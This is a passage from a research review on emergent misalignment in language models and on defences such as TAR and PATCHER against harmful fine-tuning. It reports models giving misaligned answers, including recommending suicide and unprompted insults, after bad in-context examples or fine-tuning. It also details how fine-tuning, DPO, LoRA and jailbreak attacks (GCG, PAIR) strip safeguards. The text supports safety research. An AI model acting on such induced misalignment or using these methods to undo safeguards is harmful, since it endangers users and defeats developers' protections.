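Later work shows that the effect depends on how the prompt presents the examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers to questions about money in two ways. One version presented the answers as the assistant's earlier replies and ended with a new question for the model to answer. The other presented them as excerpts from documents. The team then asked 64 questions, most of them unrelated to finance, and repeated the test with ten different sets of examples. The model gave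 misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the assistant replies and 0.6% after the documents. With reckless advice about extreme sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. People who rated a sample of the answers without knowing which version had produced them found the same gap.

The rates also vary a great deal between models. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after eight examples presented as assistant replies.

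| Model | Risky financial advice | False beliefs | Answers per figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6% | about 16% | 640 and 256 |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0% | 32 |

The zeros come from a small screening test. With no misaligned answers out of 32, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. Liu and colleagues also tested open-weight Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 72 billion weights, with 8 to 128 examples in the prompt, and found no consistent effect. The highest rate was 9.6%, from Qwen3-32B after 128 examples of sports advice, but the same advice presented as documents gave 7.7%.

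Adding examples did not steadily increase misalignment in Gemini.

| Number of examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

These figures cover only coherent answers. The decline for financial advice coincided with more refusals, but the choice of examples or the length of the prompt could also explain it, because Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples. In fine-tuning, by contrast, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually grew as the model fitted the bad data more closely.

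In Gemini, the instruction to imitate the examples mattered as much as their content. Presenting the financial advice as documents and adding an instruction to imitate its style and attitude raised the misalignment rate from 0% to 68%. The same instruction had no effect when the documents contained safe advice. In four tests, a system message telling the model to treat the examples as untrusted evidence cut the rate from 40–56% to zero, although the attacks were not adapted to the message. Grok followed the instruction when the examples appeared as its own earlier replies and mostly ignored it when they appeared as the output of a software tool.

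These results do not show whether safety training lowers the rate, because the models in the table differ in size, pretraining and much else, and Liu and colleagues did not compare versions of one model with more and less safety training. Most of the open-weight models refused or became incoherent when given the reckless examples. This is the clearest hint that refusal training may interrupt the effect in context, but another possible explanation is that small models are worse at picking up a general attitude from a few examples.

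### The same model with and without refusal training

Wang and colleagues made the comparison for fine-tuning that is missing for prompts. They fine-tuned the ordinary GPT-4o and a "helpful-only" version on the same datasets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, with three runs for each dataset. OpenAI had built the helpful-only version for internal evaluations by removing safety-related requests and refusals from the training data and then rewarding the model for answering every request. Wang and colleagues tested the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, a stricter standard than Betley and colleagues used.

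Before fine-tuning, the helpful-only model already scored 7% for misalignment. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked ordinary questions about problems in their lives, and most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, the helpful-only and safety-trained versions both became broadly misaligned, to a similar degree. Wang and colleagues concluded that safety training "does not meaningfully increase or decrease misalignment" in supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains on answers supplied in a dataset.

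Safety training did make a difference in two other experiments. After fine-tuning on ordinary answers written by people, the helpful-only model's misalignment rose to as much as three times its starting level, though mostly in areas where it had already misbehaved. The safety-trained model reached high misalignment scores only when its answers also became incoherent, and with a limit on incoherence it scored below 1%. This resembles the earlier results for refusals, where extra safety training helped more against harmless than harmful fine-tuning.

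Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and a helpful-only version of it, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. The comparison is imperfect because the helpful-only o3-mini still refused requests in some areas.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, since the model there trains on its own answers. A simplified case shows why. Suppose that a model gives a bad answer with probability p, and let z be the internal score that determines p (the logit). Supervised fine-tuning on that answer pushes z up in proportion to

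∂ log p / ∂z = 1 − p,

whereas reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for the bad answer and 0 for any other pushes it up, on average, in proportion to

∂p / ∂z = p(1 − p).

If safety training has reduced p from 0.5 to 0.01, the push from supervised fine-tuning rises from 0.5 to 0.99, but the push from reinforcement learning falls from 0.25 to about 0.01. The safety-trained model rarely gives the answer that the grader would reward, so it learns the bad behaviour slowly at first under reinforcement learning.

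This is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the coverage hypothesis. Reinforcement learning changes the weights just as supervised fine-tuning does, and OpenAI had not trained the models against simulated weight changes. Making bad answers unlikely at the current weights can still slow an attack whose training signal depends on the model's own behaviour, but not one where the attacker supplies the answers, as in the 2023 attacks on refusals.

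### How common the effect is, and how stable

Most models may not become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, training each on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences and had another model rate each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of two training runs. Three others became misaligned in one run. Across all the models, larger ones tended to show a stronger effect (r = 0.67).

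The low figure applies to insecure code and to that test. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion weights reached 40% misalignment while almost all its answers remained coherent. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect usually came late, after a model had learned most of the coding task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after eight steps but was not yet measurably more misaligned than the secure-code version. The result therefore depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts, and someone who wants a misaligned model could train for longer.

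Among these models, those with higher initial alignment scores lost more during fine-tuning (r = −0.60), even after Schreiber and Goldstein controlled for model size. The correlation partly follows from arithmetic. If fine-tuning brings every model down to 5, one that starts at 9 loses four points and one that starts at 7 loses two. But this also means the better starting point gave no lasting protection. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

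The pretrained and chat versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 allow a closer comparison. The gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code models was 3.06 points in one run and 4.42 in the other for the chat version, and 1.34 (not statistically significant) and 2.29 for the pretrained version. Chat training therefore did not reduce the damage from insecure code in this model. The chat version's gap may be larger only because it was more aligned to begin with, and chat training changes much more than safety.

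Features of the data that have nothing to do with harm can also change the result. Wang and colleagues found that 35 steps of training on secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a similarly quick recovery, but traced it largely to differences in response length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models that seem aligned after corrective training can still misbehave when the prompt contains cues from the original training data.

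### Alignment built in during pretraining

Perhaps safety training fails because it comes late and uses little data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested an earlier change, to what the pretraining text contained about AI. The researchers filtered out text about AI for one model and added text supporting alignment for another. These changes lowered misalignment before any harmful fine-tuning. But all four of the study's models became misaligned when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice, and their worst answers were about equally extreme across models.

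This result supports the prediction that training at one setting of the weights leaves a model vulnerable to later weight changes. It also counts against the idea that alignment fades only because it comes after pretraining. The amount of text could still matter, since text about AI is a small part of pretraining data.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) suggests that pretraining has some influence on how far misalignment spreads. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks, each with an "aligned" and a "misaligned" version. They varied the share of the misaligned version in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, trained the models on the aligned version, and then fine-tuned them on a narrow set of misaligned examples. The share hardly affected how far the misalignment spread on an easy task, but it seemed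 to matter on a harder one, perhaps because the models had to learn the misaligned version in pretraining before they could generalise it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the influence of pretraining in existing models. They used the activations that each test question produced before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned the model's answers to that question would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. The pretrained model's misalignment scores correlated only weakly with the scores after fine-tuning, at about 0.3 on average. So the starting model influences which questions get misaligned answers, but the fine-tuning data matter too.

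### Missing coverage or a different target

The GPT-4o comparison would support the coverage hypothesis if refusal training had made the model better aligned in general and fine-tuning had then removed the benefit. But refusal training may never have addressed this behaviour. Its examples pair harmful requests with refusals, while most of the 44 test questions are harmless, including a remark about being bored, a question about political beliefs and a request for ideas for making money quickly. If refusal training taught the model little about such questions, the safety-trained and helpful-only versions would end up equally misaligned after fine-tuning, whether or not the effects of that training survive weight changes.

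Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open-weight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed greatly in which behaviours had changed. They excluded test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data and checked for loss of ability, so that neither would count as emergent misalignment. They counted refusals as aligned for four of the eight behaviours they measured, including dangerous content and help with chemical or biological weapons. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, they compared answers with a reference and left refusals out.

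A single score could therefore hide an effect of refusal training. The safety-trained GPT-4o might have kept more of its resistance to giving dangerous instructions than the helpful-only version, but been just as deceptive or hostile. Wang and colleagues scored several kinds of behaviour and found that the profile varied with the fine-tuning dataset, but they based their conclusion about safety training on the overall score.

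This objection applies less to the pretraining experiment, because text about how AI systems behave relates more directly to a model's general conduct than examples of refusals do. Pretraining on that text lowered misalignment before fine-tuning, so its failure to do so afterwards is better evidence that the protection did not survive a change in the weights. Coverage may not have been the reason, though, since enough harmful fine-tuning might overwhelm any earlier training.

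Wang and colleagues also found evidence that prompts and fine-tuning act on some of the same internal features. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into separate features, many of them interpretable. One feature, called the "toxic persona", became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening it in the original model caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. It was also strongly active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with a shared mechanism, since describing a bad character to Gemini, without any examples, raised misalignment to 68.8% in the finance test. It remains untested whether training against one kind of attack on this feature would also protect against the other.

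### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have tested both bad examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on versions of one model that differ only in their safety training. The claim that safety training reduces misalignment from the examples but not from fine-tuning therefore rests on comparisons between different models and studies.

The closest comparison involves Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and risky financial advice. Liu and colleagues put eight examples in the model's prompt and found no misaligned answers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on this kind of advice and found that its answers became more harmful as training went on. Both teams used datasets from Turner and colleagues. The examples in the prompt had less effect than the fine-tuning, but fine-tuning used far more examples, and the two teams used different questions and judges. The comparison doesn't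 show that safety training caused the difference.

A direct test would need four measurements. Let m be the rate of misaligned answers, H a helpful-only model and S its safety-trained counterpart. The quantity of interest is

D = [m_prompt(H) − m_prompt(S)] − [m_tuned(H) − m_tuned(S)].

The first bracket is how much safety training lowers misalignment from examples in the prompt, and the second is how much it lowers misalignment from fine-tuning. The coverage hypothesis predicts that the first is clearly positive and the second is near zero. Both should be near zero if refusal training only targets a different behaviour, and positive if it makes the model more robust in general. Wang and colleagues measured only the second, which was near zero for supervised fine-tuning and positive for reinforcement learning.

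The amount of bad data would also have to be comparable. If fine-tuning on 6,000 examples makes both versions as misaligned as they can get, the second bracket will be near zero even if safety training slowed the process. Researchers could choose the number of examples for each route so that both routes give the helpful-only model the same rate of misalignment, such as 30%, and then use those numbers for the safety-trained model.

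## Adversarial training against changes to the weights

The coverage hypothesis also predicts that training a model against simulated weight changes protects it against similar changes but not against others. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences that can be used to test this, all published since 2023.

### Moving the attacker from the prompt to the weights

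In the weight-space version of adversarial training, the attacker chooses a change δ to the weights instead of a new prompt:

min_θ max_{δ ∈ S} E [ L(f(x; θ + δ), y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, often every δ of length at most ρ. For small ρ the loss rises fastest along its gradient g, so the worst change is approximately

δ* = ρ g / ‖g‖.

Each training step then needs two passes through the network. The first computes g and δ*, and the second computes the gradient at θ + δ* and uses it to update θ.

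This objective comes from work on generalization, not on defending against attackers with access to the weights. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, perturbed the images and the weights of image classifiers together, so that robustness to altered images would carry over from the training images to new ones. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM, the method that Fan and colleagues later applied to unlearning. SAM trains a model to have a low loss throughout the neighbourhood of its weights, because such models tend to do better on new data.

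Unlike δ*, the weight change from harmful fine-tuning has no fixed length, because the attacker decides when to stop. It also follows the gradient of the attacker's loss to make harmful answers more likely, while δ* follows the gradient of the developer's loss to make refusals less likely. The two directions coincide only if the same weight change does both. A model could therefore tolerate every small δ and still fail after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

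### Four ways to put an attacker into the loss

Zloczower and colleagues found that all fifteen defences use one of four forms of training loss, or a combination of two. Each starts from an ordinary alignment loss, L_align = L_s + L_c, where L_s is the loss on refusals of harmful requests and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. The attacker wants to lower L_h, the loss on harmful answers.

Six of the defences try to place the model in a region where small changes do little damage:

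max_{δ ∈ Δ} L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ).

The perturbation δ can apply to the weights or to the activations. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) applied it to the activations in *Vaccine*, because they found that fine-tuning on harmful data makes a model's activations drift and thought that this drift probably breaks its alignment. *Vaccine* trains the model to keep giving the right answers while a perturbation pushes every layer's activations in the most damaging direction. This perturbation has the same form as δ*, but with the gradient taken with respect to the activations.

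Perturbing every layer takes a lot of memory because it requires storing every layer's activations and gradients. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) uses less memory by perturbing only some layers, chosen by the size of their gradients on harmful data. Both methods closely resemble the untargeted latent training of Casper and colleagues and, like it, cover only a limited range of weight changes.

Another form tries to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would build on:

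L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ; D_h).

The second term rewards a high loss on harmful answers, and R_purge penalises useful structure in the activations for the harmful examples D_h. RepNoise makes these activations look like random noise. Its penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy between the activations and samples of noise, which measures how far apart the two sets of vectors are. The gradient on harmful examples should then be of little use to an attacker. RepNoise never evaluates the model at changed weights, so the coverage hypothesis does not predict that its protection will survive fine-tuning.

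The third form simulates an attack and sets a condition on the result:

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h).

The simulated attack can be a single gradient step or a long run of fine-tuning. The defence Booster takes one harmful step and penalises the resulting fall in L_h. CTRAP also takes one harmful step, but it trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversations, so that a real attacker would end up with a useless model. TAR, which Che and colleagues tested among their unlearning methods, simulates many steps.

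The last form aims at the same outcome without simulating an attack:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c),

where D_c holds examples of ordinary tasks. SEAM uses the coupling term to make the gradients of L_h and L_c point in opposite directions. One harmful step of size η changes the loss on ordinary tasks to approximately

L_c(θ − η∇L_h) ≈ L_c(θ) − η∇L_hᵀ∇L_c.

If the gradients are opposed, ∇L_hᵀ∇L_c is negative, so L_c rises by about η‖∇L_h‖‖∇L_c‖ and the model gets worse at everything else as it becomes more harmful. This approximation is accurate only near θ, and the gradients may no longer be opposed once the attacker has moved some distance.

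Zloczower and colleagues argue that every form of this training assumes an attacker with limited means, such as a bounded perturbation or a short simulated run. Nothing enforces the protection after the developer releases the weights. When they tested six defences, longer fine-tuning weakened the protection.

### Simulating a fine-tuning attack with TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed TAR to resist an attacker who has full access to the weights but a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. They did not design it to stop jailbreak prompts.

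The training has two phases. In the first, the developers install an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to resist tampering. To restrict hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues assigned a fixed random vector to each token and trained the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards those vectors. To protect refusals, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuses harmful requests.

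The second phase consists of an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker starts from the current weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps on data that would undo the safeguard. In the outer loop, the developers measure a tamper-resistance loss L_TR at the attacked weights and update the original weights to lower it. The whole objective is

min_θ λ_TR E_attack [ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain L_retain(θ).

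L_retain preserves general ability by combining the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the activations away from their values at the end of the first phase. For hazardous knowledge, the outer loop ran for 750 steps.

The exact gradient for the outer loop is expensive. Let θ_K be the weights after K attack steps with learning rate η, and let H_t be the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step t. If the attacker uses plain gradient descent, the chain rule gives

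∇_θ L_TR(θ_K) = (I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) … (I − ηH_{K−1}) ∇L_TR(θ_K).

TAR leaves out the product of matrices and applies the gradient at the attacked weights directly to the original weights. It also saves computation by treating the points along one simulated attack as separate attacks of different lengths, so one 64-step run supplies many examples.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacker's own loss. The model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They next maximised the entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text, which is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step. For refusals they used the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked model still favours a refusal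 over a harmful answer.

They tested the biosecurity version against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks differed in data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and the share of the weights trained. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%, and on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biosecurity.

| Model | MMLU before attack | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack (average) |
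|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR, first phase only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| TAR, both phases | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The last two rows support the prediction that training on simulated weight changes protects against similar ones. Both models had almost no measurable biosecurity knowledge before the attack, but only the one trained against a simulated attacker kept most of that protection. TAR trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps, but it also resisted real attacks, which usually lasted 500. When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64, the model resisted for longer.

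The protection reduced general ability by 10.6 percentage points on average across the biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity versions. Putting more weight on tamper resistance increased both the protection and this loss. Che and colleagues tested a released TAR model and found that it was also less fluent. Ordinary users could still fine-tune the biosecurity model on economics texts, which raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP-Bio score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. If a user's data included hazardous text, however, the fine-tuned model could lose much of its general ability.

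TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five fine-tuning attacks on several models, then tested the models with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts from HarmBench.

| Model | Starting model | MT-Bench before attack (out of 10) | Attack success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 72.5% |
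| R2D2 | Zephyr 7B | 6.0 | 78.3% |
| RepNoise | Llama-2-7B | 6.2 | 74.5% |
| Representation rerouting | Llama-3-8B | 8.0 | 84.8% |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B | 6.3 | 63.9% |

The results for R2D2 and representation rerouting are relevant to the first prediction, that robustness to prompts does not lower harmfulness after fine-tuning. The Llama model trained with representation rerouting resisted jailbreaks better than the ordinary version but complied more often after fine-tuning. R2D2, which trains directly against adversarial prompts, did no better, and RepNoise gave no visible advantage either. Neither started from the same Llama model, so these comparisons are less direct.

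### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks on TAR

In one experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues changed only the list of simulated attacks used in training. An early version of TAR had failed against attackers who fine-tuned the model first on harmless text and then on hazardous text. The team added a 64-step version of this attack to the training and repeated the tests with 500 steps.

| Simulated attacks in training | WMDP-Bio after the two-stage attacks | WMDP-Bio after all 26 attacks |
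|---|---|---|
| Without the two-stage attack | 58.7% | 44.9% |
| With the two-stage attack | 29.7% | 35.2% |

Coverage can explain the difference, but the real attackers' power cannot, because they had the same budget in both cases. In this respect the experiment is better evidence for the hypothesis than comparisons between different defences. But only two of the 26 attacks used the two-stage method, and better resistance to them accounts for only about two of the 10 points by which the overall average fell. The other 24 attacks must have recovered about eight points less on average, although the new training attack did not imitate them. Training on one kind of weight change therefore also gave some protection against other kinds.

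TAR remained weaker against some attacks that used LoRA or learning rates outside the range in training, which fits the prediction that protection doesn't extend beyond the attacks the developers simulated. Resistance also depends on the length of the attack. The first version of the paper reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the revised version claims only "hundreds of steps". Outside researchers had found that the results at 1,000 steps changed with the order of the attacker's data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software fault that had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. This accounted for part of the original resistance. After they corrected the fault, five repeats of a 1,000-step attack gave consistent results for the first 500 steps and varied after that.

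### Reusing the attack in PATCHER

TAR simulates new attacks for every update of the outer loop, so longer simulations quickly become too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a longer attack and uses it many times. The method repeats the following steps 15 times:

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps, which gives θ_att.
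2. Compute the attack vector δ = θ_att − θ, the total change that the attack made to the weights.
3. Hold δ fixed and train θ for 1,000 steps on safe answers to harmful requests.

The loss in the third step is

L_def(θ) = α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ),

where L is the loss on the safe answers and α is 0.5. The first term is low when the model would still answer safely after the attack, and the second is low when it answers safely as released. With α = 1, training became unstable and the model could produce incoherent text.

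By reusing attacks, PATCHER takes 4,500 attack steps over all of training, whereas running a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million. On the researchers' hardware, ordinary safety training took 1 hour, PATCHER 2.25 hours and TAR 2.5 hours. A version of PATCHER that runs the attack and the defence in parallel took 1.55 hours but used more memory.

The researchers justify both choices by bounding an error σ, the relative difference between the gradient that training uses and the true gradient of the safety loss after a real attack. Let the simulated attack last T_train steps and the real one T_test steps. With a small learning rate η, they show that

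σ ≤ η [ M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train) ] + O(η²).

M₋ and M₊ bound the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The first term comes from leaving out the product of matrices, as TAR also does, and it remains however long the simulation is. The second term shrinks as the simulation gets longer and disappears when the two attacks are equally long. Reusing δ for k defence steps adds about η²M₋M₊Tk when both attacks last T steps, which is small if k is not too large.

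The bound explains why a longer simulation should help, but it does not guarantee protection against the attacks in the experiments. If ηM₋ is 0.001, the full form of the bound, (1 − ηM₋)^(−T) − 1, allows an error of 35% after 300 steps and 640% after 2,000, even when the simulated and real attacks are equally long. With an error above 100%, an update could make the attacked model less safe.

The experiments matched the theory fairly well. Training against simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly as the attacks lengthened to 300 steps, and slowly after that. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 8.8% when the researchers reused each vector for 200 defence steps, 11.0% for 500 steps and 18.2% for 1,000.

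### How far PATCHER's protection extends

Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers took the pretrained version, taught it to follow instructions, and then gave it either PATCHER or another kind of safety training. Ordinary safety training used the same safe answers and number of steps (15,000) as PATCHER, so it differed mainly in having no simulated attack. In the standard attack, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. PATCHER's simulated attacks used harmful answers from the public dataset BeaverTails, and the real attacks used answers from a separate part of BeaverTails or from two other datasets.

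The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 72.6% | 57.4% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 78.5% | 68.2% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 84.5% | 77.7% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER cut the success rate by 38 points when the attacker's data came from the same source as the simulated attacks, but by less than five when it came from Toxic-DPO. This is probably because Toxic-DPO is less similar to the simulated attacks, rather than because it is a stronger attack. Toxic-DPO was the most effective of the three attacks against the ordinary model, but PKU-SafeRLHF was almost as effective, and PATCHER still halved its success rate. Overlapping teams of researchers compiled BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, so those two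 datasets probably resemble each other.

PATCHER kept some of its protection against Toxic-DPO. On two other sets of harmful requests, it lowered the success rate from 25.2% to 15.7% and from 71.1% to 57.3%. PATCHER also helped on larger models when the attacker used BeaverTails. On Llama3-8B, the AdvBench success rate was 90.7% after ordinary training and 56.4% after PATCHER, so the model still complied with most of the harmful requests.

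The size of the improvement depends on the judge. Qwen3-Max, a language model from Alibaba, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5 as a success. When four other language models judged the AdvBench answers after BeaverTails fine-tuning, the success rates ranged from 19.5% to 31.1% for ordinary training and from 14.0% to 21.9% for PATCHER. PATCHER did better under every judge, but its lead was only 5.5 to 9.2 points, compared with 38 under Qwen3-Max. A student labelled 200 AdvBench responses by hand and agreed with 42 of the 54 that Qwen3-Max had marked as harmful, so Qwen3-Max overstated some of the harm. Most of the study's other figures also rely on Qwen3-Max and have the same weakness.

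The researchers also varied the attack while still using harmful data from BeaverTails. The figures below are averages over the three sets of harmful requests.

| Change to the standard attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Alpaca instructions in place of the mathematics problems | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Learning rate twice as high | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Learning rate five times as high | 79.9% | 64.4% |
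| A different optimiser (RMSProp) | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| DPO (β = 0.1), then ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| DPO (β = 0.5), then ordinary fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| LoRA of rank 32, learning rate five times as high | 67.5% | 61.0% |

Each change removed much of PATCHER's advantage, and the DPO attacks, which train the model to prefer harmful answers to refusals, removed nearly all of it. PATCHER's simulated attacker had only made harmful answers more likely, and the probability of a refusal fell sharply after about 500 steps of DPO. Even replacing the harmless mathematics in the attacker's data with general instructions cut the advantage from 30 points to six, perhaps because general instructions interfere more with safety training.

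These results support a weaker version of the prediction that protection ends outside what the developers simulated. Protection weakens there, at a rate that depends on how the attack differs from the simulated ones. The attacks with higher learning rates are also more powerful, so they don't distinguish the effect of leaving the simulated range from the effect of a stronger attacker. The DPO and Alpaca attacks separate the two better, because both were slightly less effective than the standard attack on the ordinary model but much more effective than it on PATCHER's model.

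Contrary to the prediction, PATCHER's advantage stayed about the same as the researchers lengthened the attack on a fixed set of examples, though it shrank as they gave the attacker more examples. They suggest that a small dataset leads to similar weight changes each time, which PATCHER already trains against, while a larger one leads to more varied changes. If so, the length of an attack matters less than whether it moves the weights in a direction covered in training.

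### Testing weight-trained models with prompts

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* also tested whether training against weight changes protects a model against prompts. The researchers attacked each model, including one with latent adversarial training, with GCG's optimised strings, PAIR's repeated rewriting, and an in-context attack that puts five harmful requests with compliant answers before the real request. The table gives the success rates on AdvBench.

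| Safety training | GCG | Five harmful examples in the prompt | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.5% | 12.0% | 95.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 47.0% | 6.5% | 55.0% |
| Booster | 44.0% | 9.0% | 85.5% |
| TAR | 67.5% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Vaccine | 85.0% | 52.5% | 99.5% |
| PATCHER | 15.0% | 1.5% | 53.5% |

PATCHER resisted all three prompt attacks better than ordinary training did, although none of its simulated attacks changed a prompt. It did much better than latent training against GCG and about as well against PAIR. Ordinary training used the same safe answers for the same number of steps, so the simulated attacks on the weights probably caused the improvement over it. Fan and colleagues' experiment with SAM and optimised prefixes supports the same conclusion.

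The toy model with two weights, which refuses a harmful request with wording d when a + c·d is above 0, suggests how this could happen. Suppose the attack vector lowers a by 1. A model that still refuses the worst wording, d = −1, after the attack must have a − 1 − c above 0, so it scores more than 1 on that wording at its original weights. With c = 0.1, the model at those weights would refuse even wordings as extreme as d = −11. A model that only has to refuse at its original weights needs a just above c, and with a that low it would fail for any d much below −1. Training against the weight change forces the model to keep a margin, which also protects it against unfamiliar prompts.

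Training on weight or activation changes does not always provide this margin. TAR and Vaccine both did worse than ordinary training under all three prompt attacks. TAR's objective measures refusals only after a simulated attack and otherwise preserves behaviour on harmless text, so it has no term for refusals at the released weights. PATCHER has such a term, the loss L(θ), which may partly explain the difference. The comparison may also be unfair to TAR, because Tamirisa and colleagues began with a model that already refused harmful requests, while the PATCHER experiments began with models that had no safety training.

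Earlier work on image classifiers also found that robustness to weight changes and robustness to input changes do not always rise together. In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), adding small weight perturbations to adversarial training somewhat improved robustness to altered images, while large ones reduced it considerably. The paper attributes the gains from Wu and colleagues' method mainly to less overfitting, in which a classifier becomes less robust on new images as training continues. It suggests that large perturbations use up capacity the network needs to resist altered inputs. Vaccine's perturbations might have had this effect, but the PATCHER experiments did not test for it.

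The evidence that training against weight changes also protects against prompt attacks is weak. The prompt results appear to come from the 1.5-billion-weight model, and PATCHER's own developers ran the tests. They ran GCG for 50 iterations, a tenth of the usual number, and used a small model with four billion weights to write PAIR's prompts. None of the attacks was tailored to the defence, although adaptive attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. PATCHER's model was also far from secure against rewritten requests, since PAIR had a success rate of 53.5%.

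A similar caution applies to TAR's early resistance to prompts. The first released models were vulnerable to certain inputs because the supposedly harmless text that Tamirisa and colleagues had used to preserve general ability contained a good deal of hazardous material. They removed this weakness by cleaning the data and retraining. Their tests for tamper resistance had not measured it directly because they used only fine-tuning attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports more generally that safeguards built to survive fine-tuning remain brittle to tampering that needs no training.

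## How often defences fail under later fine-tuning

Researchers judge defences against fine-tuning by different standards, so a defence can fail by one and hold by another. Some count any rise in harm above the level at release as a failure. Others run the same attack on an undefended model and count the defence as failed if both models end up equally harmful. Hossain and colleagues count a failure only if the attacked model also keeps most of its general ability.

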